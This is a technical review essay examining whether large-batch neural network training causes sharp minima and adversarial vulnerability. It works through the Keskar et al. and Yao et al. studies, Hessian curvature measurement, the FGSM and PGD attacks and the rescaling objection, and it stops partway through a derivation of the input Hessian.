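# Large-batch training, loss curvature and adversarial vulnerability

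## Batch size, loss curvature and adversarial examples

In large-batch training, each update to a neural network averages over thousands of examples, rather than the few dozen or few hundred that used to be normal. Engineers like it because it spreads the work over many processors. However, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) reported that large batches lead to lower accuracy on new data and to "sharp" minima, where the training loss climbs steeply if the weights change a little. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) added that networks trained this way are easier to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to cause a mistake. It is less clear whether batch size itself causes these problems, because changing it also changes how noisy training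 is and how many updates the network gets.

### The training update

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on an input x whose correct label is y. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over the training set small. Computing the gradient over the whole set before every small correction would be wasteful, so minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws B examples at random and follows their average gradient:

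θ_new = θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ), with the sum over the B examples in the batch.

B is the batch size and η the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which takes N/B updates for N training examples. Most of the studies here use CIFAR-10, whose training set is 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. An epoch is then 500 updates at B = 100 and 10 at B = 5,000. No comparison between the two is neutral, because the large-batch network either gets a fiftieth of the updates in the same number of epochs or processes fifty times as many examples in the same number of updates.

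Most practitioners add momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running sum of current and past gradients, each discounted by a factor m per step. At m = 0.9, a constant gradient adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times its size. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) calls η/(1 − m) the effective learning rate, so two studies with the same η but different momentum train at different effective rates.

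### Where the noise comes from

The gradient of a minibatch equals the gradient of the whole training set plus a sampling error. If single-example gradients vary around the full gradient with variance σ², the sum of B independent draws has variance Bσ². Dividing the sum by B divides its variance by B², which leaves σ²/B. The typical error is the square root of this, σ/√B, so if σ is 8, it is 2 for a batch of 16 and 0.25 for a batch of 1,024.

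The learning rate multiplies the error along with the signal, so each update adds noise of variance η²σ²/B to the weights. Now take k updates. If the gradient hardly changes over that stretch, the weights travel a distance proportional to kη, while the noise builds up to

k · η²σ²/B = (kη) · (η/B) · σ².

For a given distance travelled, the noise depends on η/B. Doubling both η and B covers the same distance in half the updates, with the same accumulated noise. Smith and Le derive this more rigorously by treating SGD as a continuous random process. Their noise scale is η(N/B − 1), which is roughly ηN/B when the batch is a small part of the data and zero when B = N. With momentum m, the scale becomes ηN/(B(1 − m)). They tested the formula on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on 1,000 handwritten MNIST digits. The batch size that gave the best test accuracy rose in proportion to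 the learning rate across two orders of magnitude.

The formula has limits. In the same experiment, test accuracy fell quickly once η passed about 3, because the steps were too coarse for a continuous process to describe. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, likewise found that the proportional relation between learning rate and batch size fails at large learning rates and at small batches. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) distinguishes training in which noise determines the best learning rate from training at large batches, where the curvature of the loss caps the learning rate regardless of B. η/B is therefore a good guide only when noise determines the best learning rate.

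### Why anyone wants large batches

Updates must run one after another because each starts from the weights the last one produced, but separate processors can compute the B gradients within an update at the same time. Keskar and colleagues put the usual batch at 32 to 512 examples and pointed out that batches this small leave little work to divide among processors.

The incentive to use large batches has grown. *LIBRA* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers raised LLaMA 3's batch size during training from 4 million tokens (word fragments) to 16 million, and DeepSeek-V3's from 3,072 text sequences to 15,360. Doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates needed, up to a "critical batch size". Beyond that, the savings shrink and the extra data is largely wasted. A common estimate of the critical batch size is a noise-to-signal ratio, the total variance of the single-example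 gradients divided by the squared length of their mean. This ratio generally grows as the loss falls, which is why these schedules start with smaller batches.

### Curvature and how to measure it

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the shape of the loss nearby depends on its second derivatives. The Hessian H is the square matrix of these derivatives, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. A small displacement d from the minimum raises the loss by about ½ dᵀHd. The eigenvectors of H are the directions v that H only scales, so that Hv = λv, and moving a distance r along one raises the loss by about ½λr². The loss therefore rises fastest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. For the weights, this report calls the largest eigenvalue the weight curvature, λ_θ. It is large at a sharp minimum and small at a flat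 one.

A network with a million weights has a Hessian H with a trillion entries, which is impractical to store. However, one can compute the product Hv for a vector v without forming H, by taking the gradient g and differentiating g·v with respect to the weights. *Taming Curvature* (2026) reports that this takes roughly as much computation as two backward passes through the network. Power iteration needs only these products. *PyHessian* (2019) describes a version in which one draws a random v, scales it to length 1, computes Hv, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The length of Hv converges to the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue.

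Two weights are enough to see it work. Let the loss be 1.5w₁² + w₁w₂ + 1.5w₂², with its minimum at (0, 0). The gradient is (3w₁ + w₂, w₁ + 3w₂). For v = (1, 0) the number g·v is 3w₁ + w₂, and its derivatives are (3, 1), so Hv = (3, 1). Continuing from there:

| Pass | v | Hv | Length of Hv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 3.162 |
| 2 | (0.949, 0.316) | (3.162, 1.897) | 3.688 |
| 3 | (0.857, 0.514) | (3.087, 2.401) | 3.911 |
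| 4 | (0.789, 0.614) | (2.982, 2.631) | 3.977 |

The true eigenvalues are 4, along the diagonal where both weights rise together, and 2, along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. Each pass stretches the first component twice as much as the second, so the second shrinks relative to the first. A move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02 along the steeper diagonal and by 0.01 along the other.

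The method is slower in a real network because a random starting direction in a million dimensions barely overlaps with the eigenvector it converges to. Yao and colleagues iterated until the relative error was 1 in 10,000. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue largest in absolute value, so away from a minimum it can occasionally return a negative one, as *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) notes.

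### Two different curvatures

The loss depends on both the weights θ and the input x, and it has second derivatives with respect to each. Weight curvature λ_θ describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and a network has one value of it for a given data set. Input curvature λ_x describes how the loss curves when a single image changes and the weights are fixed, as in an adversarial attack, so each image has its own value.

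The loss's curvature with respect to the weights can differ greatly from its curvature with respect to the input. Yao and colleagues give the example of least squares. In its simplest form, with one weight θ and one input x, the loss is L = (θx − y)². The second derivative is 2x² with respect to the weight and 2θ² with respect to the input. With θ = 10 and x = 0.1, the weight curvature is 0.02 and the input curvature is 200. Swapping the values of θ and x swaps the curvatures.

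### Adversarial examples

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example for an input x as an input x′ that lies within a distance ε of x and that the network misclassifies. A change this small should not alter what the picture shows. The distance is commonly measured in L-infinity or L2. The L-infinity limit allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. The L2 limit requires the square root of the sum of squared changes to be at most ε, so a few pixels can account for most of the change.

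Interpreting a value of ε requires knowing the distance measure and the pixel scale. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting all of them by 8/255 changes the image by about 0.03 in L-infinity distance and about 1.74 in L2 distance. Some papers write the same L-infinity limit as ε = 8, using pixel levels from 0 to 255. The L-infinity limit also has a natural ceiling, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the scale can turn any image uniform grey.

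The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss as a straight slope around x and moves every pixel the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The attack does damage because small changes to many pixels add up. If a unit in the network adds up n pixel values with weights of average size m, the attack shifts its total by εmn. For n = 3,072, m = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, that is a shift of about 9.6, from changes that a viewer would barely notice. Logistic regression passes a single weighted sum through a squashing function, and FGSM is exactly the most damaging L-infinity attack on it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

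Deep networks bend, and the slope at x can be a bad guide to the loss a distance ε away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point within this limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) typically used seven steps of 2 pixel levels with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10.

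The same formulas serve for defence. Natural training minimises the average loss on unaltered examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the limit,

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

and in practice an attack such as PGD supplies an approximate δ for each training example before each update.

### What robust accuracy measures

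Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, and it depends on the network, the attack and ε. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8 pixel levels, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, which takes one step, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The relative gap between one-step and multi-step attacks can be much wider for a naturally trained network. One such network from Yao and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 15.25% under FGSM with ε = 0.02 and 4.46% when the attack took ten steps. A larger ε also lowers robust accuracy.

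A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also fail when one exists. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) makes the equivalent point about error rates. The bound can be very loose when there is gradient masking, which means that the loss around an image is so flat or misleading that its gradient no longer points toward adversarial examples that still exist.

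Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, observed this in a network trained only against FGSM. Within one epoch, its accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, though it still resisted FGSM. Robust accuracy measured with three-step PGD reached 86% during the collapse. Tests with stronger attacks can also overestimate robustness. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack around a defence that scored 58.61% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the standard bundle of strong attacks, and reduced its accuracy to 29.52% at the same ε. If one batch size happens to produce gradients that keep FGSM from finding adversarial examples, a comparison of batch sizes that uses only FGSM will rank that network as more robust.

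### The claimed chain

The argument from large batches to vulnerability has three links, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. **A larger batch makes training less noisy.** This is true if the learning rate stays where it was. Under the linear scaling rule η grows in step with B, usually after a warmup of smaller steps, and then η/B does not fall at all.
2. **Less noisy training ends at sharper minima.** Keskar and colleagues proposed that noise throws the weights out of narrow basins and lets them rest only in wide ones. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) fits this, with higher η/B going together with wider minima. But the learning rate may also limit curvature with no help from noise, as it does at the "edge of stability", where training on the full data set holds λ_θ near 2/η.
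3. **A network at a sharper minimum is easier to fool.** Yao and colleagues saw high weight curvature and low robust accuracy together in the networks they trained. They also warned that no such link holds in general.

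## The 2016 study that tied large batches to sharp minima

The idea that flat minima are better than sharp ones predates the interest in large batches. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* and again in *Flat Minima* (1997), described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argued that a network at a flat minimum should overfit less because it is simple, in the sense of having a short description length. If the loss hardly changes when a weight is rounded from 0.7314 to 0.7, one digit is enough to record that weight, and a network whose weights all tolerate such rounding takes few bits to write down.

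Keskar and colleagues added batch size to this argument by proposing that networks trained with large batches do worse on new data because they converge to sharp minima.

### Six networks at two batch sizes

Keskar and colleagues trained six classifiers. F1 and F2 are fully connected networks. F1 classifies MNIST digits, and F2 sorts speech from the TIMIT recordings into 1,973 classes. C1 and C3 are shallow convolutional networks modelled on AlexNet, and C2 and C4 are deeper ones modelled on VGG. The team trained C1 and C2 on CIFAR-10, and C3 and C4 on CIFAR-100, which has as many images but 100 classes instead of 10. All six networks used batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread.

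The researchers trained each network both at B = 256 and with a batch of 10% of the training set (5,000 examples for CIFAR, 6,000 for MNIST and about 72,000 for TIMIT). They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step for each weight separately, and trained until the loss stopped improving, with no time limit. They repeated every run from five random starting points. The sharpness columns give averages of the measure explained below.

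| Network | Clean accuracy, B = 256 | Clean accuracy, 10% batch | Sharpness, B = 256 | Sharpness, 10% batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (MNIST) | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| F2 (TIMIT) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| C1 (CIFAR-10) | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| C2 (CIFAR-10) | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
| C3 (CIFAR-100) | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| C4 (CIFAR-100) | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

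Large-batch training lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so underfitting does not explain the drop, although the large-batch F2 lagged slightly (98.35% against 99.99%). Clean accuracy also did not peak and then decline as training continued, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

### How they measured sharpness

Keskar and colleagues regarded the eigenvalues of the Hessian as the best description of sharpness but thought them too expensive to compute for large networks. They looked instead for the highest training loss in a small box around the final weights:

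sharpness = 100 · [max L(θ + z) − L(θ)] / (1 + L(θ)), where |zᵢ| ≤ ε(|θᵢ| + 1) for every weight i.

At ε = 0.001, a weight of 0.05 can move by up to 0.00105. If the loss at the minimum is close to zero, a sharpness of 28.58 means the loss can rise to about 0.29 inside the box, and a sharpness of 707.23 means it can rise to about 7.1. A ten-class network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Shifting each weight of the large-batch C1 by roughly a thousandth can therefore make its loss far higher than that of guessing.

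The search for the highest loss ran for only ten iterations of a standard optimizer, so the true maxima may be higher. Because a few very steep directions can dominate the worst case, a second version of the measure searched only within a random 100-dimensional subspace. On this version, C1 scored 2.18 with the small batch and 137.25 with the large one. The large-batch minimum is therefore steep in more than a few directions.

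The sharpness measure should track the weight curvature, λ_θ, close to a minimum, where the loss rises with the square of the distance. Halving ε there should divide the sharpness by four. The small-batch C1 fits this, with sharpness falling from 28.58 to 7.08. For the large-batch C1, sharpness falls only to 227.31, about a third of its earlier value, which suggests that the box extends past the region where λ_θ describes the loss well.

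Within each pair, the sharper network is less accurate, but a larger increase in sharpness does not always come with a larger loss of accuracy. Sharpness rose 167-fold on F1, where accuracy fell by 0.22 points, and only about ninefold on C3, where accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The comparison is rough because the data sets and networks differ, but one might have expected the sizes of the two effects to be related if sharpness caused most of the accuracy loss.

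### Noise, or too few updates?

Keskar and colleagues proposed that large-batch training has too little noise to push the weights out of a sharp basin, so it settles in the first basin it finds. Their measurements of sharpness during training fit this explanation. Early on, while the loss was high, sharpness was similar at both batch sizes. As the loss fell, sharpness rose steeply in the large-batch runs but stayed level and then dropped in the small-batch runs.

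Their most informative experiment combined the two batch sizes. They trained a network for 100 epochs with a batch of 0.25% of the training set (125 images on CIFAR-10) and saved the weights after each epoch. They then started a 100-epoch large-batch run from each of the 100 saved points. Runs that started from the first few epochs ended at sharp minima with poor accuracy, like runs that used a large batch throughout. Past a certain epoch, the large-batch runs ended at flatter minima and about matched the small-batch network's accuracy. Apparently a large batch does not drive the weights out of a flat region once they are in one, and the problem arises before they reach it.

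But the later starting points had been through more small-batch updates as well as more noise, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The same problem affects a sweep over batch sizes in which every network was trained for 100 epochs. Accuracy on C1 dropped sharply once the batch size passed about 500, but the number of updates also fell, from 10,000 at B = 500 to 1,000 at B = 5,000. Keskar and colleagues listed a shortage of updates among five possible causes of the accuracy gap, but judged that their data favoured a lack of exploration and a difference in the minima reached. Training until the loss stops improving partly addresses the concern about updates, but does not make their number equal.

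They also found that small-batch training moved the weights 3 to 10 times as far from their starting point as large-batch training did. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) explains this distance differently. In its experiments, the distance grew with the logarithm of the number of updates at every batch size, as it would for a particle that must cross higher barriers the further it goes. On that account, the number of updates needed to reach a minimum of width d grows exponentially with d, and a large-batch run with the same number of epochs makes too few. However, the logarithm alone does not explain even a threefold difference. On CIFAR-10, 100 epochs amount to about 19,500 updates at B = 256 and 1,000 at B = 5,000, and the ratio of the logarithms is 1.4. To account for the rest, the weights would have to move more slowly in large-batch training, and Hoffer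 and colleagues did find slower movement at batch sizes above 128.

The learning rate could affect that rate of travel, but Keskar and colleagues give no learning rate for either batch size and describe no search for a good one. Their released code reproduces some of their plots, with batches of 256 and 5,000. It trains both networks with the software library's default Adam settings, so both have the same learning rate, and stops after 20 epochs, which is about 3,900 updates for the small-batch network and 200 for the large-batch one. The runs behind the published tables may have been longer. If they also used one learning rate for both batch sizes, η/B was about 20 times lower for the large-batch CIFAR networks. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so η/B is a looser guide to noise than under plain SGD. Keskar and colleagues say that plain SGD and other optimizers gave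 similar large-batch results, but they don't give learning rates for those runs either.

The omission matters because Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trace most disagreements about batch size and accuracy to differences in tuning and computing budgets.

### Remedies that left the minima sharp

Keskar and colleagues tried several ways to improve large-batch training. They first augmented the data by flipping the training pictures, rotating them by up to 10 degrees and shifting them by up to a fifth of their size. With augmentation, the large-batch C2 reached 90.26% accuracy, against 89.82% for the small-batch network, and the large-batch C1 came within about a point of the small-batch C1. The sharpness of the large-batch C2 fell by half to 468.65, but this was still more than 50 times the original small-batch network's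 8.68.

In "conservative training", the optimizer took three Adam steps on each batch, with a penalty for moving far from the weights at the start of that batch. This raised large-batch accuracy on five of the six networks, most of all on C4, from 57.81% to 62.51%. It also tripled the number of steps per epoch, so the additional updates explain the gain at least as well as better use of each batch does. On F2, accuracy rose by 2.5 points while sharpness tripled, from 310.64 to 928.40. These results fit poorly with the claim that sharpness causes the accuracy gap, since the gap shrank or vanished in networks that remained very sharp.

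Keskar and colleagues tried adversarial training because data augmentation had helped, but clean accuracy and sharpness were about the same as in ordinary large-batch training. They also tried stability training, another method meant to make networks less sensitive to small input changes, with the same result. They were studying accuracy on ordinary test data and did not report accuracy on adversarial examples, so their study does not show whether large-batch networks are easier to fool.

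### The rescaling objection

Most of these networks' units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α therefore multiplies its output by α. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) bases an objection on this property. Multiplying every weight in one layer by α and dividing every weight in the next layer by α leaves the network's output the same for every input, but can change its weight curvature enormously.

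The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit that computes θ₂ · max(0, θ₁x). Suppose the loss is the squared error on a single data point, x = 1 and y = 1. Weights of θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 fit this point exactly. Rescaling with α = 10 gives θ₁ = 10 and θ₂ = 0.1.

| | Original | Rescaled, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second derivative along θ₁ | 2 | 0.02 |
| Second derivative along θ₂ | 2 | 200 |
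| Mixed second derivative | 2 | 2 |
| Weight curvature λ_θ | 4 | 200.02 |
| Input curvature λ_x | 2 | 2 |

Adding 0.1 to θ₂ raises the loss by 0.01 in the original network and by 1 in the rescaled one. In general, rescaling divides second derivatives within the first layer by α², multiplies those within the second by α², and leaves mixed ones unchanged. Since α can be any positive number, every minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp.

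The two networks give the same output for every input, so they also have the same adversarial examples. λ_θ can therefore differ fiftyfold between networks with the same robust accuracy.

The measure used by Keskar and colleagues is open to the same manipulation. Their box lets every weight move by at least ε, however small the weight is. A layer's weights can therefore be shrunk until the box includes the point where they are all zero, and there the output no longer depends on the input. Dinh and colleagues found no equivalent manipulation for the random-subspace version in an ordinary ReLU network. Under the older definition by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, all minima are equally flat, because α can range from near zero to very large values without changing the loss, so the region of nearly constant error around any minimum has infinite volume.

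Rescaling is even easier when a layer feeds into batch normalization. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that the normalization cancels the factor, so the next layer needs no adjustment. The objection has also led to new measures of sharpness. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) replaces ordinary distance between weights with a distance based on the Fisher information matrix, which reflects how much the network's predictions change, so rescaling no longer affects sharpness.

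Dinh and colleagues showed that comparing the sharpness of two minima means little unless their weights are of similar scale. They did not deny that, among the minima training finds, flatter ones tend to generalize better.

### Whether training itself rescales the weights

Yao and colleagues replied that this kind of rescaling does not happen when comparing copies of the same model that differ only in their training settings. They are right that nobody rescales a layer between training and measurement. But batch size is a training setting, and changing it alone can change the size of the weights.

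Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) observed this in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. They trained a nine-layer VGG network with batch normalization on CIFAR-10, using batch sizes of 128 and 8,192 for the same number of epochs. They then plotted the loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, as Keskar and colleagues had done. The small-batch minimum looked wide and the large-batch one sharp. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every update, the large-batch minimum looked much flatter than the small-batch one, although the small-batch network was still more accurate.

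The size of the weights explains the reversal. Without weight decay, the small-batch network ended with larger weights than the large-batch network, and a shift of a given size has less effect on large weights than on small ones. With weight decay, the small-batch network ended with smaller weights because it made more updates per epoch, each of which shrank the weights. Because of batch normalization, the overall scale of the weights did not affect either network's output.

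To remove the effect, Li and colleagues plotted the loss along random directions, scaled so that each filter's part of the direction had the same length as that filter's weights in the network (a filter is the set of weights that produces one output feature). The large-batch minima were still sharper, and sharper minima now had higher test error, but the difference in sharpness was much smaller than in the original plots.

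The reply by Yao and colleagues therefore does not hold in general, and the error may well favour their conclusion. They trained without weight decay, and Li and colleagues found that, under this condition, weight size made the small-batch minimum look flatter. The same problem could affect the 2016 sharpness values. In a layer followed by batch normalization, tripling every weight divides the curvature by nine and changes nothing else, and Keskar and colleagues had found that small-batch weights moved 3 to 10 times as far from their starting point as large-batch weights. The final weights probably differ in size by less than that, since both runs start from the same nonzero point. Li and colleagues judged the remaining difference by eye, from plots, so their work does not show how much of a 25-fold gap like the one on C1 would remain after correcting for weight size.

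## The 2018 Hessian study that tied large batches to adversarial vulnerability

At NeurIPS 2018, Yao and colleagues presented two measurements that the 2016 study lacked. They trained networks at different batch sizes, used power iteration to compute each network's weight curvature λ_θ, and counted the images each network still classified correctly after an FGSM attack.

### One network at eight batch sizes

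Yao and colleagues report their fullest results for a small convolutional network they call C1, which is different from the C1 in the 2016 study. They trained it without weight decay on CIFAR-10 until the training loss was 0.001 or lower, and repeated every experiment at least three times. All eight versions classified every training image correctly. The accuracies below are for test images.

| B | Clean accuracy | λ_θ, training loss | λ_θ, test loss | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.02 |
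|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.68% | 0.64 | 32.78 | 42.70% | 30.38% |
| 32 | 76.77% | 0.97 | 45.28 | 43.30% | 31.23% |
| 64 | 77.32% | 0.77 | 48.06 | 44.76% | 32.59% |
| 128 | 78.84% | 1.33 | 137.5 | 39.09% | 25.20% |
| 256 | 78.54% | 3.34 | 338.3 | 34.94% | 19.99% |
| 512 | 79.25% | 16.88 | 885.6 | 25.08% | 12.94% |
| 1,024 | 78.50% | 51.67 | 2,372 | 21.57% | 8.40% |
| 2,048 | 77.31% | 80.18 | 3,769 | 16.31% | 3.77% |

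Between the smallest and the largest batch, λ_θ on the training loss rose 125-fold and robust accuracy at ε = 0.02 fell from 30.38% to 3.77%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. Clean accuracy stayed between 76.8% and 79.3% and was almost the same at both ends, so it did not reveal the vulnerability. Robust accuracy also fell on the training set, from 48.07% to 4.14%, even though the networks had fitted those images perfectly. The decline started only above B = 64; from 16 to 64, robust accuracy rose by about two points.

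The stopping rule may account for some of the rise in λ_θ, but probably only a little. These networks minimise the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The curvature of this loss shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Other things equal, a network that stops at a loss of 0.0001 has roughly a tenth of the curvature of one that stops at 0.001, and the rule of "0.001 or lower" allows both. But the test loss is nowhere near zero, and λ_θ measured on it still rose 115-fold.

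The learning rate is harder to rule out as an explanation. Yao and colleagues trained all batch sizes under the same conditions. With a single learning rate, going from B = 16 to B = 2,048 divides η/B by 128, so the table is equally consistent with vulnerability caused by less noise or by larger batches. Like the 2016 study, theirs also did not control the number of updates. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019) found the same downward trend under the original settings and almost none when they held η/B constant.

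### Three more networks

Yao and colleagues ran shorter versions of the comparison on three other networks. C2 is a second CIFAR-10 network, and M1 is a version of the LeNet-5 digit classifier for MNIST. CR is a residual network for CIFAR-100, which means that it adds each block's input to its output.

| Network | B | Clean accuracy | λ_θ, training loss | Robust accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
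| C2 | 256 | 79.20% | 0.62 | 38% | 0.02 |
| C2 | 512 | 80.44% | 0.75 | 25% | 0.02 |
| C2 | 1,024 | 79.61% | 2.36 | 22% | 0.02 |
| C2 | 2,048 | 78.99% | 4.30 | 16% | 0.02 |
| CR | 64 | 70.81% | 0.022 | 34.48% | 0.02 |
| CR | 128 | 70.9% | 0.055 | 33.73% | 0.02 |
| CR | 256 | 68.6% | 1.090 | 28.37% | 0.02 |
| CR | 512 | 68.6% | 1.090 | 28.37% | 0.02 |
| M1 | 64 | 99.21% | 0.49 | 53% | 0.2 |
| M1 | 128 | 99.18% | 1.44 | 51% | 0.2 |
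| M1 | 256 | 99.04% | 2.71 | 46% | 0.2 |
| M1 | 512 | 99.04% | 5.84 | 42% | 0.2 |
| M1 | 1,024 | 99.05% | 21.24 | 33% | 0.2 |
| M1 | 2,048 | 98.99% | 44.30 | 19% | 0.2 |

The trend is the same everywhere, but the CIFAR-100 evidence is limited. The rows for B = 256 and B = 512 agree in six of eight published figures, including λ_θ on both the training and the test loss. Only robust accuracy on the training images differs, at 39.96% and 40.48%. Two separate training runs are unlikely to match that precisely, so someone probably copied values from one row to the other. That leaves three usable batch sizes, across which robust accuracy falls by about six points and clean accuracy by two.

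Across the twelve CIFAR-10 networks, ignoring batch size, robust accuracy falls almost steadily as λ_θ rises. At B = 2,048, C2 classifies 16% of its test images correctly under attack and C1 only 3.77%. But λ_θ for that C2 network is 4.30, and the C1 network with the nearest value (3.34, at B = 256) scores 19.99%. This is perhaps the study's best evidence that curvature itself matters, though it is still a correlation, and a change in training noise could have affected both curvature and robust accuracy.

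All of these data sets are small. One NeurIPS referee who reviewed the paper by Yao and colleagues wanted experiments on at least 100,000 training examples, because a network's behaviour depends heavily on how much data it is trained on.

### The top 20 eigenvalues, and saddle points

Yao and colleagues computed the 20 largest eigenvalues, since a single large one might reflect only one unusual direction. Power iteration can find them one at a time if, at every pass, one subtracts from v whatever part lies along the eigenvectors already found. In the two-weight example with eigenvalues 4 and 2, removing the part along the steep diagonal leaves only the other diagonal, so the iteration returns 2. Large-batch training raised all 20 eigenvalues for both C1 and M1. The researchers also moved C1's weights along the top eigenvector and plotted the loss, which rose much faster in the large-batch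 networks on both training and test images.

Yao and colleagues used the same tools to test whether large batches give poor results because training gets stuck at saddle points. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. Some researchers had argued that saddle points are the main obstacle to training in high dimensions, and a large-batch run might lack the noise to leave one. The team tracked λ_θ and the size of the gradient through training, with batches as large as the whole training set. In the large-batch runs, λ_θ kept rising while the gradient stayed clearly above zero. A run stuck at a saddle point would have had a gradient close to zero.

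This is good evidence that large-batch runs do not stall at saddle points, but weaker evidence that they end at minima. A gradient above zero also means that the weights have not reached a minimum, and the 20 largest eigenvalues are a tiny sample, since the Hessian has one for every weight. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) reports negative eigenvalues that persisted long after the loss had stopped improving. They were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones, so a search that starts from the largest would miss them. However, they may not matter much. In *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019), the sum of the negative eigenvalues shrinks in proportion to the training loss, as expected if the weights were approaching a minimum.

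Yao and colleagues found that one network, a naturally trained MNIST classifier from their adversarial training experiments, was at a saddle point and did well on test data. They also examined the loss on single training images. For one randomly chosen image, the trained network's loss had a nonzero gradient and curved both upward and downward, although the top 20 Hessian eigenvalues for the whole training set were positive. SGD minimises the average loss, so the weights need not be at a minimum for each image.

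### Curvature at the image did not predict robustness

An attacker changes the image and leaves the weights alone, so one would expect the gradient and curvature with respect to the input to predict robust accuracy better than λ_θ does. They did not. Compare two versions of C1:

| | B = 32 | B = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Input curvature λ_x, test images | 234.5 | 100.0 |
| Length of the input gradient, test images | 23.55 | 10.42 |
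| Weight curvature λ_θ, training loss | 0.97 | 16.88 |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 0.02 | 31.23% | 12.94% |

The loss around a typical image was flatter for the B = 512 network by both input measures, but FGSM fooled it far more often. Yao and colleagues concluded that neither measure correlates with robust accuracy in any of their experiments. They suggested that large-batch networks may have less stable decision boundaries (which separate the inputs a network assigns to different classes), so that a small change is enough to move an image across one.

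They found a strong correlation between weight curvature (λ_θ) and robust accuracy, but denied that the two are linked in general, giving least squares as a counterexample. Their data therefore support a correlation among networks trained in a certain way. They proposed no mechanism by which high loss curvature in weight space would produce a nearby adversarial example.

### The input Hessian of a ReLU network

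The study also contains a theorem about input curvature, which helps to explain why λ_x is such a poor guide. Take a network built from convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU units. For an image x it produces a score s_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = e^{s_k} / Σ_j e^{s_j}. The loss L is −ln of the probability of the correct class. Differentiating twice with respect to the pixels gives

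H_x = AᵀMA + Σ_k (∂L/∂s_k) · ∇²s_k.

A contains the first derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixels. M contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. Its entries are p_k(1 − p_k) on the diagonal and −p_j p_k elsewhere.

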